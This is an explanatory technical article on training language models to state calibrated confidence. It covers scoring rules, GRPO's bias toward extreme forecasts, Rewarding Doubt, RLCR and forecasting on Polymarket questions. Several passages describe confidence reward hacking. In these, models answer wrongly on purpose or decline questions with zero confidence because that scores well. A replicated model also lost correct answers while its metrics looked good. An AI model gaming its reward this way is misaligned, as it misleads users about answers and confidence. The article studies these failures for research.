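# Training Language Models on Calibration and Confidence Rewards, and How Those Rewards Are Gamed

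## Confidence, calibration and how a stated probability is scored

A language model can state a probability that its own answer is correct. Asked for the capital of Australia, it may write "Canberra" and then "confidence: 90%". The number helps a doctor or a lawyer decide when to check an answer if it is related to how often the model is right. Without specific training, it often isn't. Several research groups have therefore trained models with rewards for well-placed confidence, for agreement among repeated answers, or for saying "I don't know". Each reward is a formula, and training moves a model toward whatever behaviour scores highest under it, which may or may not be an honest report of uncertainty. Below, q is the stated confidence, the probability the model writes, and p is the success probability, the actual chance that its answer is correct.

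Early work on this idea, from 2022, used models that are now several generations old. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow each arithmetic answer with a confidence such as "61%" or "medium". They used supervised learning on about 10,000 labelled examples, but noted that reinforcement learning with a suitable scoring formula would be more principled. Later that year, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had Anthropic's models judge the probability that a proposed answer was true, and trained them to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. The predictions were good on familiar kinds of question, but the probabilities were often badly off on new kinds. Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that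 the confidence a chat model states in words or digits is often more accurate than the probabilities it assigns to its own text.

### How rewards change a model

In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers to a training question, and each complete sampled answer is called a rollout. A grader, which may be a string match, a program or another model, gives each rollout a numerical reward. An optimizer then changes the model's parameters to make rollouts with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable. Training includes no examples of how to express doubt correctly, so it can only reinforce behaviour that the model already produces occasionally.

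Many of the experiments in later sections use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a cheaper alternative to methods that train a second model to predict rewards. GRPO samples a group of rollouts on the same question and converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

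Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a reward for the stated confidence also makes the reasoning and answer in that rollout more or less likely.

If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Using recorded solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick (2026) estimated in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong.

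The division by the standard deviation is optional. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) recommends dropping it because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. It also follows from the formula that, in confidence training, the division can give a tiny difference in confidence reward as much weight as a correct answer. If eight answers are all wrong, and seven get a reward of 0 while one gets 0.01 for a slightly better confidence, that one has an advantage of +2.65. A single correct answer among seven wrong ones would have the same advantage under a reward of 1 or 0. Without the division, the wrong answer's advantage would be a hundred times smaller than the correct answer's.

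### Why a correctness-only reward favours guessing

The standard reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 by rewarding correct answers in this way. An answer with probability p of being correct receives p on average, while "I don't know" receives 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being correct therefore receives 0.05 more on average than an abstention, and a wrong guess is not penalized, as in a multiple-choice exam without negative marking.

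Under GRPO, this reward can discourage abstention but never encourage it. Suppose that seven of eight rollouts abstain and one guesses. If the guess is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38. If it is wrong, all eight rewards are zero and the group does not change the policy.

The reward does not depend on the stated confidence q, so a model that writes "99%" after every answer is not penalized for it. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* that a confident wrong guess and an abstention produce the same training signal. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured overconfidence after this kind of training in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and the section on their method gives the results. Another later section covers a proposal by Kalai and colleagues to penalize wrong answers based on an announced confidence threshold.

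### Four ways to score confidence

Calibration means that answers given with confidence q turn out correct a fraction q of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the definition into a single number. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

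ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average q in bin|

The best possible expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The choice of bins affects the ECE, because overconfidence and underconfidence inside one bin cancel out. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width and Kadavath and colleagues used bins with equal numbers of predictions, so ECE figures from different papers are not strictly comparable.

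AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means random ranking and 1 means perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged.

The Brier score and the log score both grade each answer separately. Let q be the stated probability that an answer is correct, and let a be 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is (q − a)², averaged over answers, and lower is better. It lies between 0 and 1, and a model that always states 50% gets 0.25 whether its answers are right or wrong. The log score is ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and higher is better. It has no lower bound, and a wrong answer scores −4.6 at 99%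 confidence and minus infinity at 100%.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that the expected score is best when the stated probability is the true one. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines:

expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on q, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when q = p. For the log score, setting the derivative of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) with respect to q to zero also gives q = p.

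A small change to the formula can make a scoring rule improper. If the penalty is the plain difference |q − a| instead of the squared difference, a model with p = 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.48 if it states 60% but only 0.40 if it states 100%. Training on that formula would teach the model to exaggerate.

The proof also assumes that p is fixed, but a model in training chooses its answer as well as its confidence, and the answer determines p. The leftover term p(1 − p) is zero whether the answer is sure to be right or sure to be wrong. If the Brier score is the only reward, a deliberate mistake with q = 0 therefore scores as well as a certain success, and better than an honest attempt at a hard question. This allows confidence reward hacking, in which a model deliberately answers wrongly or gives up, and states low confidence, because that scores better than trying.

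### Perfect calibration without information

A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% after every answer has an ECE of 0, because all its answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy agree. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its confidence can't help anyone pick out which answers to check. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

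Two other imaginary models are also right 60% of the time, with 90% accuracy on the easy half of the questions and 30% on the hard half. The first states 90% confidence on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones. The second can tell the halves apart equally well but states 100% and 80%.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | −0.67 |
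| 90% on easy questions, 30% on hard | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 | −0.47 |
| 100% on easy questions, 80% on hard | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.28 | minus infinity |

ECE does not distinguish the top two rows, and AUROC does not distinguish the bottom two. The Brier score distinguishes all three because it penalizes both poor calibration and poor discrimination, so a single Brier score does not show which fault a model has. It rates the overconfident model worse than the constant one, although the overconfident model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones far better.

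Stating the same confidence for every question can match or beat a trained model. Lin and colleagues compared their fine-tuned GPT-3 with a single fixed confidence, chosen on the training questions. On unfamiliar multiplication and division problems, the fixed confidence had a Brier score of 0.153 against the model's 0.155, and a calibration error of 0.085 against 0.190. The model did much better on questions with several correct answers, where its Brier score was 0.220 against 0.341. A low ECE after training should therefore be compared with the ECE of a constant confidence on the same questions.

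### Confidence from repeated answers

Uncertainty can also be measured without a stated probability, by asking the model the same question many times and checking how much the answers agree. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, self-consistency, that samples many lines of reasoning and keeps the most frequent final answer. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The share of samples that give the most frequent answer can also serve as a measure of confidence.

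Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced, takes the whole spread of answers into account. It has three steps. The model samples several answers. A second model, or the same one, groups together answers that mean the same thing, the test being whether each implies the other in the context of the question. The entropy of the groups is then

semantic entropy = −Σ s ln s

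where s is each group's share of the samples. (This is the version for cases where only the text is available. The original also uses the model's probabilities for each answer.)

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times. Six answers mean Canberra, in various wordings, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Self-consistency picks Canberra, with an agreement of 0.6. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. Yu and colleagues convert the entropy to a scale from 0 to 1 by raising e to the power of minus the entropy, which gives 0.41. The same ten samples therefore give a confidence of 0.60 or 0.41, depending on the conversion, and neither is guaranteed to equal p.

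In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found that semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for an entropy computed over exact wordings. The step that groups answers by meaning can go wrong. In one of their examples, it separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year, so the measure indicated uncertainty where there was hardly any. A more basic limit is that a model can give the same wrong answer consistently. A model that has learned a common misconception may answer "Sydney" ten times out of ten when asked for the capital of Australia, which gives a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not catch errors of this kind.

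### Three meanings of "honest uncertainty"

Researchers use "honest" to describe several properties of a confidence score, and a model can have one without the others. Most often, they mean that confidence matches accuracy, which ECE measures. A model that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time has this property in full. A more demanding property is that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Users need this second property to decide which answers to check.

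The remaining meaning is honesty about the model's internal states. Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can communicate what it represents internally and does not misrepresent it. They concede that a calibrated model could still be dishonest in a way, by imitating a well-calibrated speaker without sharing that speaker's beliefs, though they thought this unlikely for their own model. Their training labels show how calibration and honesty can differ. Each label was GPT-3's average accuracy on a type of problem, so the correct answer to 10 × 10 could get a low confidence label merely because GPT-3 was bad at two-digit multiplication in general. Kadavath and colleagues raised a related worry that a model may learn how hard questions are for anyone rather than what it knows itself. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data and found each somewhat better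 at predicting its own successes than the other's, which is evidence of limited self-knowledge.

One way to measure confidence in the inner sense is to treat the spread of a model's repeated answers as its real uncertainty, then train its stated confidence to match. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses roughly this method. By that standard, the model that wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten should state 100% confidence. It would be reporting its own state faithfully, but it would be as badly calibrated as possible on questions like that one.

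## Scoring only the confidence: Rewarding Doubt and event forecasting

A proper scoring rule rewards an honest probability as long as the model cannot influence the outcome. Trainers can ensure this by fixing the answer before the model states its confidence and rewarding only the confidence, or by asking for the probability of an outside event, such as an election result. If training changes the answer and the confidence together, a model can learn to answer wrongly on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem.

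### Rewarding Doubt

Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained language models to follow each answer with a whole number from 0 (certainly wrong) to 10 (certainly right). Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) published a later version under the same title at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Dividing the number by ten gives the stated confidence q. The reward is the log score with a floor:

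reward = ln max(q, 0.001) if the answer is correct
reward = ln max(1 − q, 0.001) if the answer is wrong

The floor limits the penalty for a wrong answer at confidence 10 to 6.9. The trainers then rescale the reward to lie between −1 and 1, which does not change the best confidence to state.

Stangel and colleagues describe the scheme as a betting game, in which a higher confidence is a larger bet. Raising the confidence from 7 to 9 improves the reward for a correct answer from −0.36 to −0.11, but worsens the reward for a wrong one from −1.20 to −2.30. For a model with p = 0.7, the larger bet lowers the average reward from −0.61 to −0.76. The extremes of the scale are the best choice only when the model is nearly certain that its answer is wrong or right. By the formula, 0 beats 1 only if p is below about 2.2%, and 10 beats 9 only if p is above about 97.8%.

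### Whether the answer receives a training signal

As with the Brier score, a deliberate mistake with confidence 0 earns the maximum reward. To deter this, Stangel and colleagues added 0.25 to the reward for every correct answer in their 2025 version. The bonus would be too small on its own because, assuming the rescaling is linear, an honest attempt with the bonus earns more than a deliberate mistake only when p is above about 70%.

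The training procedure does more than the bonus to keep the model from learning to make deliberate mistakes. The model first writes its answer, which is added to the prompt, and then generates only the confidence. The optimizer uses the reward to adjust the probabilities of the confidence tokens, not the answer tokens. A high reward may still follow a deliberate mistake, but it does not make the mistake more likely next time. The bonus also has no effect on the best confidence to report, because the answer is already right or wrong when the model chooses a number.

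The protection is incomplete because the same parameters produce both the answers and the confidences. An update that makes "0" more likely after a doubtful answer can also change the answers. The reward neither favours nor corrects such changes.

### Results and transfer

The main experiments used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and a set of trivia questions called TriviaQA. The optimizer was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second model to predict rewards and compares each reward with the prediction. Before training, the models mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more. The table gives the results before and after training.

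| Model | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 → 0.026 | 0.68 → 0.88 | 66.6% → 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.533 → 0.148 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 41.9% → 41.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.362 → 0.130 | 0.58 → 0.89 | 52.4% → 52.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.321 → 0.092 | 0.56 → 0.86 | 66.9% → 68.3% |

Accuracy hardly changed, as expected if the answers received no direct training. The rise in AUROC shows that the models learned to give lower confidence to wrong answers, rather than just lowering confidence on all answers.

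The models already contained much of the information needed to judge whether their answers were correct. Stangel and colleagues also trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. The probe had a lower ECE than Rewarding Doubt on all four models and an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.87. Reinforcement learning mainly taught the models to put this information into words, though Rewarding Doubt had a higher AUROC than the probe on three of the four.

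The method also improved calibration on QAMPARI, a dataset of questions that each have several correct answers. The model states a confidence for every answer it lists. ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082, but AUROC rose only from 0.60 to 0.69.

Transfer to new kinds of question was weaker. A model trained on TriviaQA had an ECE of 0.115 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, down from 0.448 before training. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, its ECE rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293. A constant confidence would have done about as well on MedQA and better on CommonsenseQA. The trained model was right on about 63% of TriviaQA questions, 52% of MedQA questions and 72% of CommonsenseQA questions, so if it had stated 63% every time, its ECE would have been about 0.115 on MedQA and 0.085 on CommonsenseQA. AUROC is better evidence of transfer. It rose from 0.51 to 0.66 on MedQA and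 from 0.54 to 0.64 on CommonsenseQA, so the trained confidence carried some information about unfamiliar questions, but both scores are well below the 0.86 that the same method reached on TriviaQA.

### A replication in which the model stopped answering

Yu and colleagues retrained Rewarding Doubt as a baseline for their own method, which a later section covers. They used the original settings and released code, but trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. On new HotpotQA questions, ECE was 0.176 for a Llama model, 0.161 for a Qwen model and 0.099 for a Mistral model. All three were several times higher than the best ECE on TriviaQA in the original experiments.

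The Mistral model also began to decline questions, with answers such as "unknown". Yu and colleagues counted these as wrong.

| Questions | Declined before training | Declined after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.2% | 34.5% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| TriviaQA | 0.0% | 9.9% | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| MS MARCO (web searches) | 0.1% | 12.1% | 37.5% | 17.6% |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 0.4% | 27.6% | 41.9% | 19.3% |

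On HotpotQA, the model declined a third of the questions without any loss of accuracy, which suggests that it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, as an honest model might. On NQ-Open, however, it lost more than half of its correct answers. On MS MARCO, accuracy fell by 20 percentage points although the model declined only 12% of the questions, so its remaining answers must have become worse too. The comparison is not exact, because the untrained model had a different prompt and gave 16 sampled answers per question instead of one. But another Mistral model, which Yu and colleagues trained on HotpotQA with an additional reward for correct answers, also gave one answer per question and was right on 31% of MS MARCO questions and 39% of NQ-Open questions.

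The usual measures of confidence do not show this damage. The Mistral model's AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.91, the highest among the five methods Yu and colleagues tested on it. Declining questions makes a high AUROC easy to reach, because each declined question counts as a wrong answer and its low confidence correctly ranks it below the right answers. If every declined question had confidence 0 and every correct answer had confidence above 0, the AUROC over the questions the model tried to answer would be only about 0.83.

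Yu and colleagues link the behaviour to the form of the reward, under which declining with confidence 0 scores as well as the best-scoring wrong answer. This explains why the reward did not discourage declining, but not why declining became more common, since the original procedure does not reward the answer. It is at least as plausible that training the confidences changed the answers as a side effect, because the same parameters produce both. One could test this by taking the answers from the untrained model and only the confidences from the trained one, which would also remove the problem in practice.

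This possible side effect depends on the model. On HotpotQA, the Llama model stated a confidence of 0 for 32.6% of questions and the Mistral model for 47.2%, but the Llama model declined to answer only 6.9%, fewer than before training. When it stated 0, it usually still gave an answer. For example, it answered a question about a memorial park in Omaha with "Fontenello Park", which was wrong, and stated a confidence of 0. Two larger Qwen models had no comparable loss of accuracy. Their average accuracy over the four datasets fell from 39.8% to 38.7% for the model with 14 billion parameters and rose from 41.5% to 43.3% for the one with 32 billion.

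### SaySelf and ConfTuner

SaySelf (Xu et al., 2024) was a predecessor of Rewarding Doubt. It first samples several answers to each question, then uses supervised training to teach the model to state a confidence based on how much those answers agree, along with a written explanation of its doubts. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the stated confidence according to whether the answer was correct.

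Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, replaced both stages with a single supervised one. After the model has written an answer, they read off the probability it assigns to each possible confidence from 0% to 100%. If w(c) is the probability of writing confidence c, and a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the quantity to minimize is

loss = Σ w(c) × (c − a)²

This loss is the average Brier score over every confidence the model might have stated. Reinforcement learning would estimate it by sampling a few confidences, while ConfTuner computes it exactly. Averaged over outcomes, the loss equals Σ w(c) × (c − p)² plus p(1 − p), so it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence nearest to p. The loss applies to an answer the model has already written and does not reward changing that answer.

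Li and colleagues trained on HotpotQA and compared ConfTuner with SaySelf, which they retrained on the same base models. For a Llama model, ECE on new HotpotQA questions was 0.480 before training, 0.336 with SaySelf and 0.041 with ConfTuner. ConfTuner lowered ECE from 0.677 to 0.103 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for a Qwen model. The loss is a proper scoring rule with the same optimum for every model, but training may stop far short of that optimum.

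### Forecasting real events

A forecaster can't answer wrongly on purpose, because it states only a probability and real-world events determine the outcome. For a forecast, p is the chance that the event happens, q is the probability the model states, and a is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. They collected 10,000 real questions and later added 100,000 computer-generated ones. For each real question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned in writing and stated a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score, −(q − a)². An output without a readable probability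 got −1, the worst possible reward, so the model could not gain by refusing to forecast.

The remaining way to cheat is to find out the outcome. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes led it to memorize the outcomes. All test forecasts came after the last training question had been settled. They also had another model search the test headlines for information from after the forecast date, and removed the questions where it found any.

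The table gives the results on 1,265 test questions, where a constant 50% would score 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Same model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with GRPO, without division by the standard deviation | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

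ReMax is an optimizer that subtracts a baseline from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The model trained with it scored slightly better than o1, a much larger model that was among the strongest at the time, and the difference was statistically significant. Both scored clearly worse than the betting market. In a simulation with one bet on each question, the trained model earned $52 and o1 earned $39. The trained model can profit despite a worse average score than the market's because it only needs to be right often enough on questions where it disagrees with the market price.

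Later forecasters also learn to look for evidence. The model in *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) searches the web and reads pages before each forecast, and the Brier reward shapes these searches as well as the final number. Searching makes leaks harder to prevent, so the environment filters out material published after the forecast date. On 265 questions, the model scored 0.254, against 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model that newer ones have since overtaken. This is weak evidence of skill. The earlier Polymarket experiment had nearly five times as many questions, and its 95% confidence interval was still about ±0.012, so a difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. If the score is defined as in that experiment, both models also did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

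Training on questions that are still open avoids the leak altogether. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system in which a model gathers evidence on unresolved questions, makes a forecast, and receives its reward once the outcome is known. The drawback is that the model can't learn from a question until then.

A good forecasting score does not guarantee good reasoning. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewards based on a single outcome can teach models to rationalize that outcome. Suppose an event with a 10% chance happens. A rollout that predicted 60% gets a higher reward than one that predicted 10%, and training reinforces its arguments as well as its probability. Over many similar questions, these errors tend to cancel out in the stated probability, but there is less reason to expect this for the written arguments, which differ from question to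 question. The survey also calls for comparing this kind of training with a separate tool that adjusts a model's probabilities afterwards, using equal data and computing power for both. Such a tool could lower the ECE without changing the model.

### How GRPO distorts a proper score

Turtel and colleagues also tried standard GRPO, which divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. The resulting model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Many of the standard GRPO model's extreme forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. In one case it wrote "almost zero" in its reasoning and then forecast 0.000. Extreme forecasts are sometimes justified, but both models had the same questions and Brier reward, so the optimizer must have caused the difference.

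Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, explain why. All rollouts on a question face the same outcome, so their rewards differ only because their forecasts differ. Let r(q, 1) be the reward for stating q if the event happens, and r(q, 0) the reward if it does not. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ the same quantities if it does not. Without the division, the average advantage of stating q is proportional to

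p × (r(q, 1) − μ₁) + (1 − p) × (r(q, 0) − μ₀)

The two means are the same for every q, so under a proper scoring rule this expression is highest at q = p. With the division, it becomes approximately

p × (r(q, 1) − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) × (r(q, 0) − μ₀) / σ₀

The two outcomes now have different weights. If most forecasts are above 50%, rewards vary more when the event does not happen, because a scoring rule penalizes large errors steeply. This makes σ₀ larger than σ₁, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the gain.

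Suppose an event has probability 0.7, and a group scored with the Brier reward has two rollouts that state 70% and two that state 80%. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.09 for 70% and −0.04 for 80%, so the 80% forecast is 0.025 above the group mean. If it does not happen, the rewards are −0.49 and −0.64, and the 80% forecast is 0.075 below the mean. Its average advantage is 0.7 × 0.025 − 0.3 × 0.075 = −0.005, so training without dividing by the standard deviation correctly favours 70%. The standard deviations are also 0.025 and 0.075, so dividing by them makes the advantage +1 if the event happens and −1 if it does not. The average advantage becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training favours 80%.

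The same thing would happen in a group split between 90% and 99%. When the forecasts in a group lie close together around an average m, with standard deviation s, the formula with the division reduces to

average advantage ≈ (2p − 1) × (q − m) / s

For any event with p above 0.5, a forecast above the group's average has a positive advantage, whatever that average is. Training therefore pushes forecasts up to the top of the scale, and for p below 0.5 it pushes them down to the bottom. The improper penalty |q − a| creates the same incentive. Replacing the log score with the Brier score would not help, because the expression no longer depends on the scoring rule. Early in training, when forecasts are spread evenly over the scale, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and the division introduces no bias. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that the bias appears once forecasts gather around the true probability and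 grows as the forecasts become more extreme.

Their experiments are consistent with this account. In the simplest one, a toy model chose among 99 probabilities for questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes". Under standard GRPO with the log score, it learned to choose the highest available probability for every category where that chance was above 50% and the lowest for every category where it was below. Its ECE was 0.239, and removing the division lowered it to 0.002.

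Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing one gene in a biology experiment would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in a cell. The results below are for genes that were not in the training data.

| Optimizer | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
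| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy, measured as the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, was almost the same for all three optimizers, so a team that tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to standard GRPO, because Bereket and Leskovec tested it at a late stage, after its score on held-out data had begun to fall, to see where it would end up. They trained only with the log score and checked the Brier score by calculation. The Polymarket experiment includes a training run on the Brier score.

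Removing the division may make a model's text less readable, but the evidence is mixed. In the Polymarket experiment, the model trained without it sometimes mixed Chinese and English or wrote gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text and for missing explanations. With these penalties and the larger training set, gibberish became rarer, and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme. In the gene experiment, however, the models trained without the division gave a valid probability in all but at most one of 5,608 outputs.

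The bias can also affect a model's confidence in its own answers. If all rollouts on a question give the same answer, they are all right or all wrong, just as all forecasts of an event are scored against the same outcome. If the model gets 70% of such questions right, standard GRPO would push its stated confidence toward 100%, even with a proper scoring rule as the reward. Rewarding Doubt and its replication used PPO, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so this bias can't explain their results.

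## Rewarding correctness and calibration together: RLCR

Damani and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) in July 2025 and published it at ICLR in 2026. Unlike Rewarding Doubt, RLCR trains the answer and the confidence together. It rewards correct answers as well as calibrated confidence, which avoids the incentive for deliberate mistakes.

### The reward and its best strategy

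With a = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as before, the reward is the correctness-only reward minus the Brier score:

reward = a − (q − a)²

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², which lies between 0 and 1, and a wrong one earns −q², which lies between −1 and 0. Subtracting the average Brier score derived earlier, (q − p)² + p(1 − p), gives

expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p)
= p² − (q − p)²

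The last term is zero when q = p, so an honest report earns p² on average. With p = 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 and stating 90% earns 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving its most probable answer. A second candidate with a 30% chance of being right earns at most 0.09. A deliberate mistake with q = 0 earns 0, which is less than any honest attempt with a chance of success.

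Damani and colleagues prove a more general version. Let S(q, a) be a proper scoring rule written as a penalty, and let λ be the bonus for a correct answer. The most probable answer with q = p is optimal if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

For the Brier score, the left side is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough. The scoring rule therefore has to be bounded.

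The theorem describes the best strategy but does not guarantee that training finds it. The reward also makes the advantage of a correct answer depend on the stated confidence. If two rollouts state the same confidence q, the correct one gets 2q more reward than the wrong one, whereas under the correctness-only reward the difference is always 1. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%, so a correct answer to a hard question gets little reinforcement when the model rightly states low confidence.

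### Experiments on Qwen2.5-7B

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence. They used GRPO with 32 rollouts per question and left out the division by the standard deviation, a step that Bereket and Leskovec showed causes overconfidence. They also rewarded the model for following the required format.

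One model trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with only one, and a third with neither, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. Another model trained on 15,000 math problems with numerical answers, which a program can grade almost without error.

The table compares RLCR with the untrained model, correctness-only training, and correctness-only training with a separate classifier. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that learns to predict whether the first model's answers are right. The columns for new tasks give averages over six datasets after HotpotQA training and five after mathematics training.

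| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA: correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: correctness-only and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
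| Mathematics: untrained model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics: correctness-only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics: correctness-only and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration on the tasks it trained on, with almost no loss of accuracy. The classifier did about as well on HotpotQA and ranked mathematics answers better, but RLCR did better on new tasks and needs only one model. Damani and colleagues suggest that a single model can use the same internal representations to solve a problem and to judge the solution. The best AUROC on HotpotQA, 0.72, came from a simpler measure, the average probability that the correctness-only model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Those probabilities were far too high, with an ECE of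 0.36, because the model has usually reached an answer in its reasoning before it writes it out.

### Overconfidence after correctness-only training

The correctness-only model's ECE of 0.37 on HotpotQA is what a model with 63% accuracy would get by always stating 100% confidence. Nearly all of the correctness-only model's stated confidences were between 90% and 100%. On CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time, this high confidence made the model look well calibrated by coincidence.

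Training on correctness alone lowered ECE on the training task from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model's confidence was already near the maximum and its accuracy rose towards it. On new tasks, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. A drop in ECE on the training task is therefore no evidence that the model judges its answers better.

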